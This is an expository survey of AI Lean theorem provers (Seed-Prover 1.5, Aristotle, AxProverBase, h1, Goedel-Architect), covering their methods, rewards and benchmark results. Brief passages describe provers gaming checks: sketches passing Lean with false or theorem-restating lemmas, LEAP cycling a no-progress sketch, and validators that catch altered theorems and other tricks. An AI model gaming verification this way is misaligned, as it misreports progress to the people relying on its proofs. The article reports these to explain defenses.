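For harder theorems, ByteDance added a model that writes sketches. Given the formal statement and a proof in ordinary language, it writes the intermediate claims as separate lemmas before the main proof. One example is the theorem that a polynomial p that is never negative can be written as a sum of squares. The sketch treats p = 0 separately. For any other p, one lemma states that p = h²q, where q is always positive, and another states that q is a sum of two squares. A third combines them to show that p is also a sum of two squares.

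As the earlier example with b = 2 showed, a sketch can pass Lean's check even when a lemma is false. It can also pass if a lemma simply restates the theorem. ByteDance therefore combined Lean's check with the judgment of language models. The sketch model's reward is

R = 1 if N ≥ 3, S_FL ≥ 0 and S_NL ≥ 0.7, and R = −1 otherwise.

Here N is the number of lemmas, S_FL is the score from Lean's check of the structure, and S_NL is the score for lemma quality. A model that writes proofs in ordinary language first checks whether each lemma is true. A single false lemma gives the whole sketch a quality score of −1. ByteDance used this model because it took less compute than using a Lean prover to disprove the lemmas.

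A language model then judges whether the sketch makes the problem easier. It rejects lemmas that are trivial or leave out a variable they need, and main proofs that pass all the work to a lemma with the same conclusion as the theorem. If the sketch survives, the judge rates how well it matches a good plan and how useful its lemmas are, each out of ten, and computes

score = (0.4 × plan + 0.6 × lemmas) × (lemmas used / valid lemmas proposed).

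For instance, a sketch rated 8 for its plan and 9 for its lemmas scores 8.6 if the main proof uses all five lemmas, but 6.9 if it uses only four. The lower score would narrowly miss the threshold if 0.7 in the reward corresponds to 7 on the judge's scale.

The judge can make mistakes. Its instructions warn about Lean's conventions for undefined operations, such as 1/0 = 0, because these can make a reasonable-looking lemma false. But they also say that the logarithm of every negative number is 0, which is not how Mathlib defines it. A mistaken judgment can reward a bad sketch or penalize a good one, but it can't make a false theorem pass, because Lean still has to check a proof of every lemma.

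Kung and colleagues found a similar judge useful in LEAP. Their experiment covers only one problem, A5 of the 2025 Putnam competition. LEAP solved it within two runs with the judge but failed in all eight runs without it. In one failed run, LEAP expanded the definitions in a goal, then reversed the change and proposed the original goal as a new lemma. Lean accepted the sketch although it made no progress, and LEAP repeated the cycle until its budget ran out.

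### Prove, disprove or decompose

The complete system combines the agent and the sketch model with a model that writes proofs in ordinary language:

1. The language model writes an informal proof of the theorem, organized into lemmas.
2. The sketch model turns it into a Lean sketch.
3. The agent tries to prove or disprove each lemma, with a budget of 3 × 3. It can work on several lemmas in parallel.
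4. If the agent disproves a lemma, the sketch model revises the sketch.
5. If the agent can do neither, the program treats the lemma as a new theorem and returns to step 1.
6. The search ends when every lemma has a proof or when the program reaches its maximum depth, initially four levels.

On PutnamBench, if the search reached this depth without success, the program restarted from the theorem with the lemmas it had already proved. Restarting allowed a total of up to eight levels.

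The agent and the program treat a failed proof differently from a disproof. If a proof fails, the lemma may only be too hard, so the program divides it further, whereas a disproof shows that the plan is wrong. Dividing lemmas can quickly increase their number. Starting from one lemma, if every lemma had to be divided into three more, four levels of division would add 120 lemmas.

### Results of the second version

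ByteDance tested the agent alone as well as the complete system. Budgets are per problem, in days of work by a single GPU:

| System | Budget | PutnamBench | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, medium setting | 18 GPU-days | 331 | 35% | 9% |
| Version 1.5, agent alone (8 × 8) | about 0.4 GPU-days | 359 of 660 | 57% | 10% |
| Version 1.5, complete system | 10 GPU-days | 580 of 660 (88%) | 80% | 33% |

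The agent alone did better than the first version on all three benchmarks with about one forty-fifth of the computation. The largest gain was on FATE-H, where it searched Mathlib most often. But the agent had also been trained more, including on problems from graduate textbooks, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from search or from checking one lemma at a time.

The complete system used about 25 times as much computation as the agent alone and solved more than three times as many problems on FATE-X, where the agent had made almost no progress over the first version. This suggests that dividing theorems into lemmas helps most when the agent can't solve a problem directly. To confirm this, ByteDance would need to give the agent alone the same 10 GPU-days.

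The second version also proved the first five problems of the 2025 Olympiad within 16.5 hours, again using Seed-Geometry for Problem 2. This later test did not change the official result from July. On the 2025 Putnam competition, it solved 11 of the 12 problems within nine hours, using up to 40 GPU-days per problem. It also proved 15 problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, though the paper describes them as relatively simple.

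The PutnamBench record did not last long. Requena and colleagues list Seed-Prover 1.5 with 581 of 672 problems solved as of January 2026, behind Aleph Prover, from the company Logical Intelligence, with 668.

Seed-Prover 1.5 solved every Putnam problem except A5. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a general-purpose coding agent solved all 12, using Seed-Prover's formal statements. On A5, the agent repeatedly got stuck on the main lemma, which the researchers blamed on the length of the text the model had to keep track of. They gave that lemma to a separate agent, without the rest of the proof, and the system then solved the problem. The whole proof took 34 hours.

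## Aristotle: stepwise search inside a lemma loop

Aristotle, from the startup Harmonic, divides theorems into lemmas, as Seed-Prover does. Seed-Prover's model writes a lemma's whole proof before Lean checks it, whereas Aristotle searches for the proof one step at a time, as AlphaProof does. *Aristotle* (Achim, Best et al., 2025) describes a system with two levels. At the inner level, a search program tries to replace each `sorry` placeholder in a Lean file with a proof. At the outer level, a language model plans the proof in ordinary language, turns the plan into a list of lemmas for the search, and revises the list if the search fails. A separate program handles geometry.

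### States and actions

A state in Aristotle's search is usually a single goal with its hypotheses. The program starts with one state for each `sorry` in the file. If an action leaves several goals, the program usually gives each its own state. But if some of the goals contain an undetermined value, as 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5 did in the earlier example, it keeps all the goals together in one state.

An action is a piece of Lean text with one or more tactics, and it can include comments in ordinary language. It can also state an intermediate claim and leave `sorry` as the proof, which creates a new state for that claim. One action can therefore sketch part of a proof, whereas each step in BFS-Prover is a single tactic.

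The model's prompt contains the current state, the actions that led to it and, if available, an informal proof. Lean needs only the state to continue, but Achim and colleagues found that including the earlier actions made the model less likely to go in circles. It also let the search follow a few coherent strategies instead of branching at every state.

People can supply the sketch themselves. *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026) describes a project to verify a multiplication algorithm, in which Aristotle filled in the proofs of stated lemmas and left the rest of the code unchanged.

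### Merging equivalent states

Different sequences of actions can lead to the same state. In the example with a + b = 3 and a − b = 1, suppose the prover has shown that a = 2 and b = 1. It can substitute a and then b, or b and then a. Either way, the goal becomes 2² − 1² = 3 with the same hypotheses. A search tree would contain this state twice, and the program might do the same work twice.

Aristotle merges two states if their goals, hypotheses and variable names match. This turns the search tree into a graph, in which several paths can lead to one state and a proof found there counts for all of them. Passing values back through a graph can take longer than through a tree, because in the worst case the program has to visit every state. Achim and colleagues saw no such bottleneck in practice.

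Aristotle also merges sampled actions that have the same effect and uses their combined frequency as its prior, the policy's preference among actions. BFS-Prover scores a tactic by the probability of its exact text, which penalizes a step that the model can write in many ways. Suppose the model writes one step in five ways, each with probability 0.1, and another in only one way, with probability 0.3. Scored by exact text, the second step looks three times as likely as any version of the first. After sampling and merging, the first step makes up about half the samples and the second about 30%. The difference matters even more when actions contain comments, because the model can word a comment in many ways without changing the mathematics.

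### Choosing an action and then a goal

Like AlphaProof, Aristotle searches an AND/OR structure with a variant of the PUCT rule. It chooses the action with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the action's estimated value plus an allowance for uncertainty. Among the goals that action creates, it then works on the one most likely to make the action fail, which is the goal with the lowest lower confidence bound (its estimated value minus an allowance for uncertainty).

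AlphaProof also tends to start with the hardest goal, which can save work. Suppose an action creates two goals that must both be proved, one with a 90% chance of being provable and the other with a 30% chance, and settling either one takes 100 steps. If the program starts with the easier goal, it goes on to the harder one 90% of the time, for an average of 190 steps. If it starts with the harder goal, it goes on to the easier one only 30% of the time, for an average of 130 steps.

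### Disproving goals during the search

Some goals are hard to prove because they are false. For every state with a single goal, Aristotle adds the option of proving the goal's negation. If it proves the negation, it can drop the state and every action that depends on it.

The earlier tactic `clear hdiff` shows why this is useful. It leaves only the hypothesis a + b = 3 for proving a² − b² = 3. BFS-Prover may keep searching below this unprovable state, but Aristotle can refute the goal with a = 3 and b = 0, which give a² − b² = 9. Aristotle may also try a false goal early, because such a goal is likely to look like the hardest one an action created.

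AlphaProof also tries to disprove statements, but Aristotle tries to disprove individual goals within a search. Trying to prove a goal's negation uses part of the search budget, which is wasted if the goal is true.

### Hidden reasoning and written comments

Before proposing an action, the model reasons in text that it can't see at later steps. The program varies how much reasoning it allows. The model also writes comments inside the action, which stay in the proof and keep part of the plan visible at later steps. In one proof in Harmonic's report, the model writes a comment that a map is injective, then proves this in several commented steps of Lean code.

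Harmonic's researchers forced the model to write comments early in training. After they stopped, the model still wrote them almost everywhere, which the researchers take as confirmation that comments help the search. This evidence is fairly weak because the model learns from its own successful proofs. Once most of those proofs contain comments, the model may keep writing them whether or not they help. A comparison with a model trained without comments would be more convincing.

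### From an informal proof to lemmas

The outer level prepares a theorem for the search in four stages:

1. The language model writes an informal proof of the theorem.
2. It reorganizes the proof into a sequence of lemmas that build on each other and have very short proofs.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean.
4. Lean checks the statements, and the model corrects any that produce errors.

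At each stage, the model gets further prompts to review and edit its first answer. The search then attempts the lemmas before the theorem and can later use the ones it proves.

In the fourth stage, Lean gives feedback on statements that don't have proofs yet. It can detect an unknown name or a type mismatch, but not a lemma that is false or irrelevant. Here are two possible lemmas for the running example:

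```lean
-- Lean rejects this: no function has this name
lemma squares_diff (a b : ℝ) (hsum : a + b = 3) (hdiff : a - b = 1) :
    Real.squared a - Real.squared b = 3 := by sorry

-- Lean accepts this, although it is false
lemma b_value (a b : ℝ) (hsum : a + b = 3) : b = 1 := by sorry
```

The model dropped the hypothesis a − b = 1 when it translated the second lemma into Lean. Lean reports only a warning about `sorry`, but the search can disprove the lemma with a = 0 and b = 3. The search can therefore show that a lemma is false even when Lean reports no error in how the model wrote it.

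The informal proof need not be correct either. In one draft for Problem 4 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model used "decreasing" for three different kinds of sequence, including those that merely decrease at some point. It wrote that a strictly decreasing sequence of positive integers must eventually become constant, which is a contradiction in terms. Achim and colleagues report that Aristotle kept the draft's main ideas and fixed the mistake when it formalized the argument.

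### A failed attempt and its revision

If the theorem still has no proof after the search, the program marks each lemma as proved or unproved and returns the list to the language model. The model keeps the proved lemmas and adds new ones, and Lean checks the new statements as before. The model is prompted to consider whether the search failed because the plan is unworkable or because the plan is sound but its steps are too large for the search.

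Lau (2026), in *Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, documents a failed attempt at the last problem of the 2009 Olympiad. A grasshopper makes n jumps to the right, with n different lengths, and there are n − 1 forbidden points, none of which is its final position. The task is to prove that it can order the jumps so that it never lands on a forbidden point. After about eight hours, the hosted version of Aristotle returned four proved lemmas and an unproved theorem:

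| Name in Lean | What it states | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `PS_last` | The last landing point is the sum of all the jumps | Proved |
| `PS_swap` | Swapping two neighboring jumps changes only the landing point between them | Proved |
| `PS_swap_eq` | A formula for the new landing point | Proved |
| `maximizer_swap_in_M` | If a highest-scoring order lands on a forbidden point, swapping the jumps on either side leads to another forbidden point | Proved |
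| `grasshopper` | The theorem | Unproved |

Aristotle's summary described the missing step as a counting argument. An order's score is the sum of its permitted landing points. If the highest-scoring order landed on a forbidden point, the swaps would supposedly produce at least n forbidden points, but there are fewer than n.

Lau's files contain only the final result, but they can illustrate how a revision would work under the procedure in Harmonic's report. The model would keep the four lemmas, and it might add the counting argument as a fifth. Lau treats that argument as the hard part that remains. In fact it fails, as a small case shows. Let the jumps be 1, 3 and 4, and let the forbidden points be 3 and 4:

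| Order of jumps | Landing points | Forbidden points hit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1 | 4, 7, 8 | 4 | 15 |
| 3, 4, 1 | 3, 7, 8 | 3 | 15 |
| 1, 4, 3 | 1, 5, 8 | none | 14 |
| 4, 1, 3 | 4, 5, 8 | 4 | 13 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 8 | 4 | 9 |
| 3, 1, 4 | 3, 4, 8 | 3 and 4 | 8 |

With three jumps and two forbidden points, both of the highest-scoring orders land on a forbidden point. The one order that works scores lower. The theorem is true, but splitting this plan into smaller lemmas would not make it work.

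If the revision stated the counting argument as a lemma, the search could use this case to disprove it. In the next revision, the language model could keep the three lemmas about landing points, which don't depend on the score, and try a different argument. But Achim and colleagues mention only two labels, proved and unproved, so it is unclear whether the language model would be told that the lemma was false. Seed-Prover 1.5 does distinguish a disproof from a failed proof.

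### Training the policy and the value function

One pretrained language model serves as both policy and value function. Harmonic trained it by expert iteration on a large collection of statements, many of them translated into Lean automatically. The policy learned from proofs that the search found, excluding trivial ones. If a statement came with an informal proof, another model checked whether the Lean proof followed it, and Harmonic discarded the Lean proofs that didn't. Harmonic also rewrote intermediate goals as separate theorems, so one long proof could provide many training examples.

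The value function learns from proved states and from nearby states that the search either disproved or failed to prove after significant effort. Disproofs provide reliable examples of unprovable states, which AlphaProof's training data lacked. A failed search is weaker evidence that a state is unprovable, as experiments with HyperTree Proof Search showed. Requiring significant effort should reduce this problem, but Achim and colleagues don't define the threshold or test its effect.

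Aristotle can also keep training while it works on a difficult problem. It attempts the theorem and the lemmas from several plans, and if the theorem remains unproved, it retrains the model on those searches and tries again. AlphaProof does this with variants of the problem, while Aristotle uses lemmas from its own proof attempts. Training on a lemma from one plan can help the model prove lemmas in another.

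Retraining also helps when a problem relies on unfamiliar definitions for which Mathlib has only a few basic results. The model has to combine these results in long sequences, and it can learn from the combinations that worked in earlier attempts. Achim and colleagues say that retraining solved problems the original model couldn't solve with the same search budget. They give no figures, and equal search budgets would not include the compute used for retraining.

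### The 2025 Olympiad and other results

Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The two-level system proved Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5 in Lean, and the geometry solver solved Problem 2. People translated the problem statements into Lean by hand, but Aristotle wrote its own lemma statements. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, a language model with programming tools first proposed candidate answers.

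Harmonic calls the result equivalent to gold because human contestants with five complete solutions earned gold medals. The researchers retrained the model, ran many copies of the lemma process in parallel, and revised individual plans several times. They don't say how long the solutions took.

The geometry solver is based on DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. Its core program, Yuclid, derives as many facts as it can from a diagram. Given prepared diagrams, it solves 17 of 30 problems on a standard test without adding any constructions, taking about 0.4 seconds on one processor core.

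Problem 1 is about lines through points in a triangle, and people usually solve it using the fact that a line crosses at most two sides. This is obvious in a picture but awkward to prove in Lean, so Aristotle used an algebraic argument about permutations instead. For Problem 5, it first proved a bound with calculus and later replaced that proof with a call to `nlinarith`, the solver for nonlinear inequalities.

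During training, Aristotle also proved several theorems that were missing from Mathlib, including the Gauss–Lucas theorem on the roots of a polynomial's derivative. In chapters of Terence Tao's Lean version of his analysis textbook, it found four false exercises and proved all the others it received. One false exercise claimed that a function f has derivative L at x₀ exactly when, for every positive ε, all x close enough to x₀ satisfy

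|f(x) − f(x₀) − L(x − x₀)| < ε|x − x₀|.

At x = x₀ both sides are 0, so the strict inequality fails. Aristotle gave a counterexample in which f is 0 everywhere. For two other exercises, it found proofs that didn't use one of the hypotheses.

Harmonic has since reported results outside mathematics. In *Aristotle Learns to Code*, the company claims a score of 96.8% on a benchmark for verifying computer programs.

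### Harmonic's comparison with Seed-Prover

According to Achim and colleagues, Aristotle and the first Seed-Prover both use a separate geometry system, combine informal reasoning with feedback from Lean, divide problems into lemmas and reuse the lemmas they have proved. The main difference Achim and colleagues identify is that Seed-Prover refines whole proofs, while Aristotle searches step by step.

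The Aristotle paper calls it notable that both approaches reached gold-medal level at the same time, but Seed-Prover's certified score was only at the silver-medal level. The two systems also had different models, training data and computing budgets, so even an exact tie would be weak evidence about the value of stepwise search.

The report omits many details needed for a closer comparison. It says the model has over 200 billion parameters, at least 60 times as many as AlphaProof's, but doesn't give the exact size or the amount of computation Harmonic used for training or for the Olympiad. It claims favorable scaling without giving scores at different budgets, and it includes no results on miniF2F or PutnamBench. It also has no ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system at a time, so we can't tell how much of Aristotle's success came from merging states, disproving goals,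 revising lemmas, retraining or simply using a large model.

### Tests of the hosted system

Outside researchers can submit problems to Aristotle over the internet, but they can't see how it works on them or, as Yuan and colleagues note, its internal computing budget. Harmonic later introduced Aristotle Agent, which can work for up to 24 hours without assistance, according to *Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev Touts Autonomous Mathematician as Harmonic Unveils Aristotle Agent*. Later scores may reflect a design quite different from the one in the 2025 report.

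The most detailed independent result comes from Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a private set of 100 advanced undergraduate and graduate problems. Aristotle proved 86 of them, which put it 14th in the table of October 29, 2026, behind several general-purpose models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proved all 100 for an average of $0.56 per problem, using Mathlib search and Lean in at most 40 turns. Another specialized system, AlephProver, also proved all 100.

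The conditions differed in ways that mostly favored Aristotle. It could submit a file with separate lemmas, while the general-purpose models had to fit everything inside one proof. It also used a newer version of Lean and had web access, which Vals AI could not turn off. Aristotle proved 46 of the 60 problems on which it searched the web and all 40 of the others. It probably searched more often on harder problems, so the difference doesn't show that searching hurt. Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes the ProofBench results, leaves Aristotle off its chart and notes that Aristotle runs in its own harness.

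On ProofBench, Aristotle proved a theorem from algebraic geometry about how the dimension of a variety drops when a hypersurface cuts it. The proof includes about 450 lines of supporting theory, because Aristotle first had to prove several general results about dimension in commutative algebra. According to Vals AI's notes, no language model proved this theorem, but that must be out of date, because three Claude models now have perfect scores.

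Other comparisons come from developers of competing systems. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) reports that Aristotle solved 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, compared with 11 for Seed-Prover 1.5 and 12 for its own system, which uses Claude Opus 4.7. It also lists Aristotle as proving 6 of 23 theorems on another benchmark, FormalQualBench, but marks that result as unvalidated.

In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested Aristotle on a much larger task, formalizing the main results of two research papers. They report that Aristotle failed on both after tens of hours, while their own system, LeanMarathon, proved all seven target theorems and the lemmas they needed. LeanMarathon also works from a list of lemmas, but it keeps them in a shared file and has a separate agent check that the target statements match the paper before any proving begins. The researchers argue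 that a single agent working on a whole paper tends to drift from the intended theorem, and that one wrong statement can waste hours of later work.

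## General-purpose models in a simple Lean loop

The general-purpose models that beat Aristotle on ProofBench had Lean and a way to search Mathlib, but no search tree, value function or fixed procedure for making lemmas. Several groups built provers this way in 2026. The model edits a Lean file, reads the errors and open goals, and repeats until the proof passes or the budget runs out. Goedel-Prover-V2 needed special training to revise its own proofs, but the leading general-purpose models of 2026 can do this without any training by the prover's developers. This raises the question of how much the more elaborate procedures still add.

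### AxProverBase: the case for a minimal agent

A new prover often combines a new design with a stronger language model, so its score doesn't show which of the two helped. Requena and colleagues built AxProverBase as a simple baseline for separating the two effects. In each round, the model can run one batch of searches before it writes a complete proof. If the proof compiles in Lean, a second model checks it for changes to the theorem and other tricks. After a failure, the model updates a short set of notes. The next round starts from those notes, the failed proof and its errors.

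The researchers added these parts one at a time, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 PutnamBench problems. Without feedback, all the models they tested solved only about 5% of the problems in 20 independent attempts. Revising with Lean's errors gave the largest gain, and memory gave the second largest. The notes led to 7% more proved theorems than showing the model its last five attempts, at 20% lower cost. Library and web search helped least.

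The full system also made 53% fewer errors in names and 26% fewer in syntax than the version with feedback alone, while the number of proofs that failed with unsolved goals stayed about the same. The model therefore spent more of its rounds on the mathematics.

With one attempt of 50 rounds per problem, AxProverBase solved 54.7% of PutnamBench. Hilbert, a system that repeatedly divides theorems into subgoals, had solved 55.9%, but with a limit of about 1.9 billion tokens per problem compared with AxProverBase's 4.2 million. However, Hilbert used an older Google model, so this comparison mixes differences in method with differences in model, a problem AxProverBase was meant to fix.

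### The h1 loop

Moalla and colleagues, at Meta's FAIR laboratory, give the model more freedom in h1. A run works as follows:

1. The model receives the theorem in a Lean file that already imports all of Mathlib.
2. On each turn, it reasons and uses a tool. An editing tool replaces one passage of the file with another, and Lean compiles the file at once and returns the errors and open goals.
3. Between edits, the model can search Mathlib by meaning, by the form of a theorem or by exact text. It can also test a fragment in Lean without touching the file, or ask for the goals at a chosen position.
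4. When the model submits the file or reaches its turn limit, a separate validator called SafeVerify checks the proof.
5. If SafeVerify rejects the proof, a language model with its own instructions summarizes the attempt. The next round starts from the current file, the reason for the rejection and the summary.

The loop continues until SafeVerify accepts a proof or the run reaches its spending limit. In the earlier example with a + b = 3 and a − b = 1, the model wrongly claimed that b = 2. In h1, it would have to rewrite only one line:

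```lean
-- the passage to replace
  have hb : b = 2 := by linarith

-- its replacement
  have hb : b = 1 := by linarith
```

This edit removes both errors from the log. The saving is trivial in a six-line proof but large in one of several thousand lines.

The prover's only records of earlier rounds are the summary and the file itself. Moalla and colleagues therefore instruct the summarizing model to keep proved lemmas and useful theorem names, and to present the prover's unproved claims as unproved. If a summary stated as fact that the theorem was false, the prover might never check that claim again. They also tell the summarizing model to leave out any suggestion that the problem is too hard.

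The prover's instructions forbid it from giving up because a problem is famous or unsolved. On six open Erdős problems, one attempt with these detailed instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions, with each attempt limited to $150.

h1 doesn't force the model to plan or write lemmas, but its instructions recommend dividing a hard proof into lemmas and using `sorry` to see the subgoals. So a comparison between h1 and a system built around lemmas mainly tests whether the model or a program should decide when to divide the proof.

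### What h1 solved

GPT-5.5 solved 670 of PutnamBench's 672 problems in single runs, at an average cost of $9.17 per problem. The last two problems took eight more attempts each, and the statement of one had been corrected by then. Including those attempts, the estimated average is $17.86. Aleph Prover, which has also solved all 672, cost about $74 per problem by its developer's figures.

h1 solved 90 problems on FATE-X using GPT-5.6 Sol. With the same model, the six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad cost about $8 each, and h1 proved 14 of the 23 theorems on FormalQualBench, a benchmark at the level of doctoral qualifying exams.

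Moalla and colleagues then tested h1 on 236 statements from Formal Conjectures, a collection of research problems written in Lean. h1 proved eight that the collection listed as open, two of them only after the researchers corrected the Lean statements. One of the eight concerns W(k), the smallest N such that any coloring of the numbers from 1 to N with two colors contains k equally spaced numbers of one color. h1 proved that W(k)/2ᵏ grows without limit as k increases. In several other cases, it disproved a statement that didn't express the intended conjecture.

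### Goedel-Architect: a plan revised as a whole

These scores owe a lot to recent models, so the more useful tests give h1 the same model as a system with a prescribed workflow. Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Architect*, describe a system that works from a blueprint, a set of definitions and lemmas that lead to the theorem. The blueprint also records which earlier results each proof may use. The system works as follows:

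1. A model writes the blueprint as a Lean file without proofs. Lean checks the statements, and a program checks that no lemma depends on itself through a chain of others.
2. Separate agents try to prove the lemmas in parallel. Each agent sees only its own lemma and the results that lemma may use.
3. An agent that fails reports either that the lemma seems too hard or that it seems false, with a proof of its negation if possible.
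4. The model revises the blueprint. It can repair a false lemma, divide a hard one or change what a proof may use, and it keeps the lemmas that already have proofs.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat up to 16 times on PutnamBench. Seed-Prover 1.5 keeps dividing each difficult lemma separately, which Chung and colleagues say can waste effort on a strategy that won't work. Revising the whole blueprint lets the model change the strategy.

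With DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, the first blueprints led to proofs of 200 PutnamBench problems. Revisions raised the total to 508, at $0.44 per problem. With up to four attempts and informal proofs as a guide, it reached 597, at $1.47 per problem.

h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 508 problems at an estimated $0.46 each. With a larger budget it solved 598 in a single attempt each, at an estimated $1.08 per problem. The two systems are effectively tied on the number solved, and h1's price advantage is uncertain. Meta ran the model on its own machines, so Moalla and colleagues had to estimate what a commercial provider would have charged. The models also weren't quite the same, because a larger DeepSeek model wrote some of Goedel-Architect's informal proofs.

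h1's result depends heavily on the summaries between rounds. Without them it solved only 554 problems, at $1.96 each, which is fewer than Goedel-Architect solved and at a higher price. So a loop that only returns Lean's errors doesn't match the blueprint system.

Moalla and colleagues also criticize the simple agent that Goedel-Architect's developers used as a baseline, which was so weak that it made the blueprint look more necessary than it was. Given the same model and 32 attempts per problem, that agent solved 54.5% of a 200-problem sample, while h1 solved 89% of the full benchmark with one attempt per problem.

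### AlphaProof Nexus and the Erdős problems

The full version of AlphaProof Nexus, a 2026 system from Google DeepMind, is more elaborate than h1. It keeps many proof sketches, has language models rate them, and develops the best ones while several provers, including AlphaProof, try to fill the gaps. The basic version is a simple loop like h1, but without dedicated search tools for Mathlib. Moalla and colleagues tested h1 on six open Erdős problems for which DeepMind had published detailed results, using the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

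On five of the problems, a single h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time, at an average of $121 per success. The full version of Nexus succeeded 76% of the time at $317, and three attempts by the basic version succeeded 75.4% of the time at $191. The comparison leaves out the sixth problem, Erdős 125, because h1 never solved it and so has no cost per success there. These are the success rates on all six problems:

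| Attempts per problem | h1 | Nexus, basic version | Nexus, full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8% | 35.7% | 71.7% |
| 3 | 79.7% | 63.4% | – |
| 6 | 82.9% | 76.1% | – |
| 10 | 83.3% | 81.8% | – |

The full version is slightly ahead with one attempt, so h1's higher success rate in the five-problem comparison comes from leaving out Erdős 125. h1's lower cost on the other five is a better argument for the simple loop, especially since the published costs for the full version don't include AlphaProof.

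### Longer attempts against repeated ones

h1's attempts can be much longer than those of the basic Nexus loop, and this may explain much of its lead with one attempt. A prover with money left over can either continue the current attempt or start a new one. A longer attempt keeps its proved lemmas and its notes on what failed, whereas a new attempt also escapes any mistakes in them.

On the five Erdős problems, extending a single h1 attempt reached a success rate of 82.5% for an average of $138 per problem, including failures. Three shorter attempts cost $202 to reach the same rate. Repeated attempts reached higher success rates at larger budgets, but the best choice varied by problem. On Erdős 152, ten parallel attempts reached 87.5% for $483, a higher rate than any smaller number of attempts achieved at that price.

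An invented example by Moalla and colleagues shows when repetition is better. Suppose that 80% of attempts succeed after $1, 10% succeed after $100, and 10% fail after $100. A single attempt succeeds 90% of the time and costs an average of

0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $100 = $20.80.

Now suppose that two attempts run side by side and both stop when one succeeds. At least one finishes early 96% of the time, and the average cost is

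0.96 × $2 + 0.04 × $200 = $9.92.

The pair succeeds 99% of the time at less than half the cost, because it seldom needs a long attempt. It therefore makes sense to start over when attempts tend to either succeed quickly or get stuck, and to continue when a long attempt keeps making progress.

### Where a workflow did better

Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with a prescribed workflow on 707 problems, and report only two that a workflow solved and h1 didn't with a comparable model. But nearly all of the 707 come from PutnamBench, where few problems remain unsolved. Both exceptions come from much smaller sets of harder problems.

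The full version of AlphaProof Nexus solved Erdős 125 in half its attempts, but all 16 h1 attempts ended with Lean timing out in a way the harness couldn't recover from. Moalla and colleagues blame the interface, but the problem's difficulty may also have contributed, since the basic version of Nexus solved it in only one of ten attempts.

The other is a theorem about groups called BurnsidePrimeDegree. MerLean, a system that recursively divides a theorem into smaller ones, proved it with Claude Opus 4.7 in just over three hours, using a plan with 32 parts. With the same model, h1 failed in 11 attempts that together took 255 hours and cost $6,000, but h1 succeeded with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. On FormalQualBench as a whole, MerLean solved ten problems with Opus 4.7 and h1 solved nine, though MerLean spent $118 per solved problem and h1 spent $44.

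Workflows can also be faster, because several agents can work at once. Numina-Lean-Agent solved the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in about 65 hours of combined running time, including its time on A5, where it used several agents. h1 with GPT-5.2 took about 161 hours, but h1 cost $565, well under Numina's budget of $1,800. Numina also used three different models, so the systems differ in more than design.

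### What the interface contributes

Even two simple loops can give very different results with the same model. Moalla and colleagues gave h1 and AxProverBase the same 100 PutnamBench problems, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem. AxProverBase solved 18 and h1 solved 69, including all of those 18. These are the averages for the 51 problems that only h1 solved, with costs calculated from the listed token prices:

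| | AxProverBase | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the proving model | 287 | 275 |
| Tokens written | 5.97 million | 0.63 million |
| Tokens read | 4.24 million | 23.13 million |
| Share of reading from cache | 0.04% | 78.8% |
| Cost per problem | about $20 | about $5 |

AxProverBase and h1 called the model about equally often, but AxProverBase generated almost ten times as much output because it produced a complete proof every round. h1 used more than five times as much input as AxProverBase, but most of it was text the provider had already processed and cached, which costs a tenth of the normal input price and a sixtieth of the output price.

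On one problem from 1972, AxProverBase tried to compile 287 proofs and spent its full $20 budget. Of these, 175 failed because of an invalid import and 84 because of a syntax error. h1 solved the same problem for 15 cents, with 20 edits, three fragment tests and one submission.

The gap between h1 and AxProverBase looks unusually large with Gemini 3 Flash, because the model often imports files that don't exist. Requena and colleagues found bad imports in 56% of its failed proofs, compared with 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.5 and the same $20 limit, h1 solved 61 of the 100 problems, while AxProverBase solved 54.7% of the full benchmark in its developers' tests. The problem sets and budgets differ, but the gap seems much smaller with a model that rarely makes import errors. h1 still did better in all six model settings that Moalla and colleagues compared.

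With only the file and Lean's response to each edit, h1 solved 49 of the 100 Putnam problems with Gemini 3 Flash and 49 of the FATE-X problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The full set of tools raised these scores to 69 and 63. Adding back any one of the search tools, or the ability to test fragments, recovered most of the gain. Removing one tool from the full set lowered the score by at most four problems. The model seems to need some way to look things up, but the choice of tool doesn't matter much.

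Search helped AxProverBase less than it helped h1, perhaps because AxProverBase's model gets only one batch of searches before it has to write a whole proof. In h1, the model can search, try a theorem, read the error and search again.

The loop also stops the model from quitting early. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can stop without a valid proof, whereas h1 starts another round. With Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code solved 63 FATE-X problems using its own tools and 73 using h1's Lean tools and instructions. h1 solved 83. On one problem, Claude Code with h1's tools submitted the same file 170 times. h1 edited the file after each of 17 failures and solved the problem.

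### How long to work between summaries

A model that summarizes its work very often loses useful detail and can't benefit from cached text. If it summarizes too seldom, its context fills up with old errors and abandoned ideas. Moalla and colleagues varied the maximum number of turns between summaries:

| Turns between summaries | Putnam problems solved, of 100 | FATE-X problems solved, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
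| 1 | 50 | 39 |
| 10 | 72 | 65 |
| 200 | 60 | 52 |

Summarizing after every turn cost about twice as much per solved problem as summarizing after ten turns. With 200 turns, most of the input came from the cache and was cheap, but the model solved fewer problems. These are single runs, so small differences mean little, but the pattern is the same on both benchmarks.

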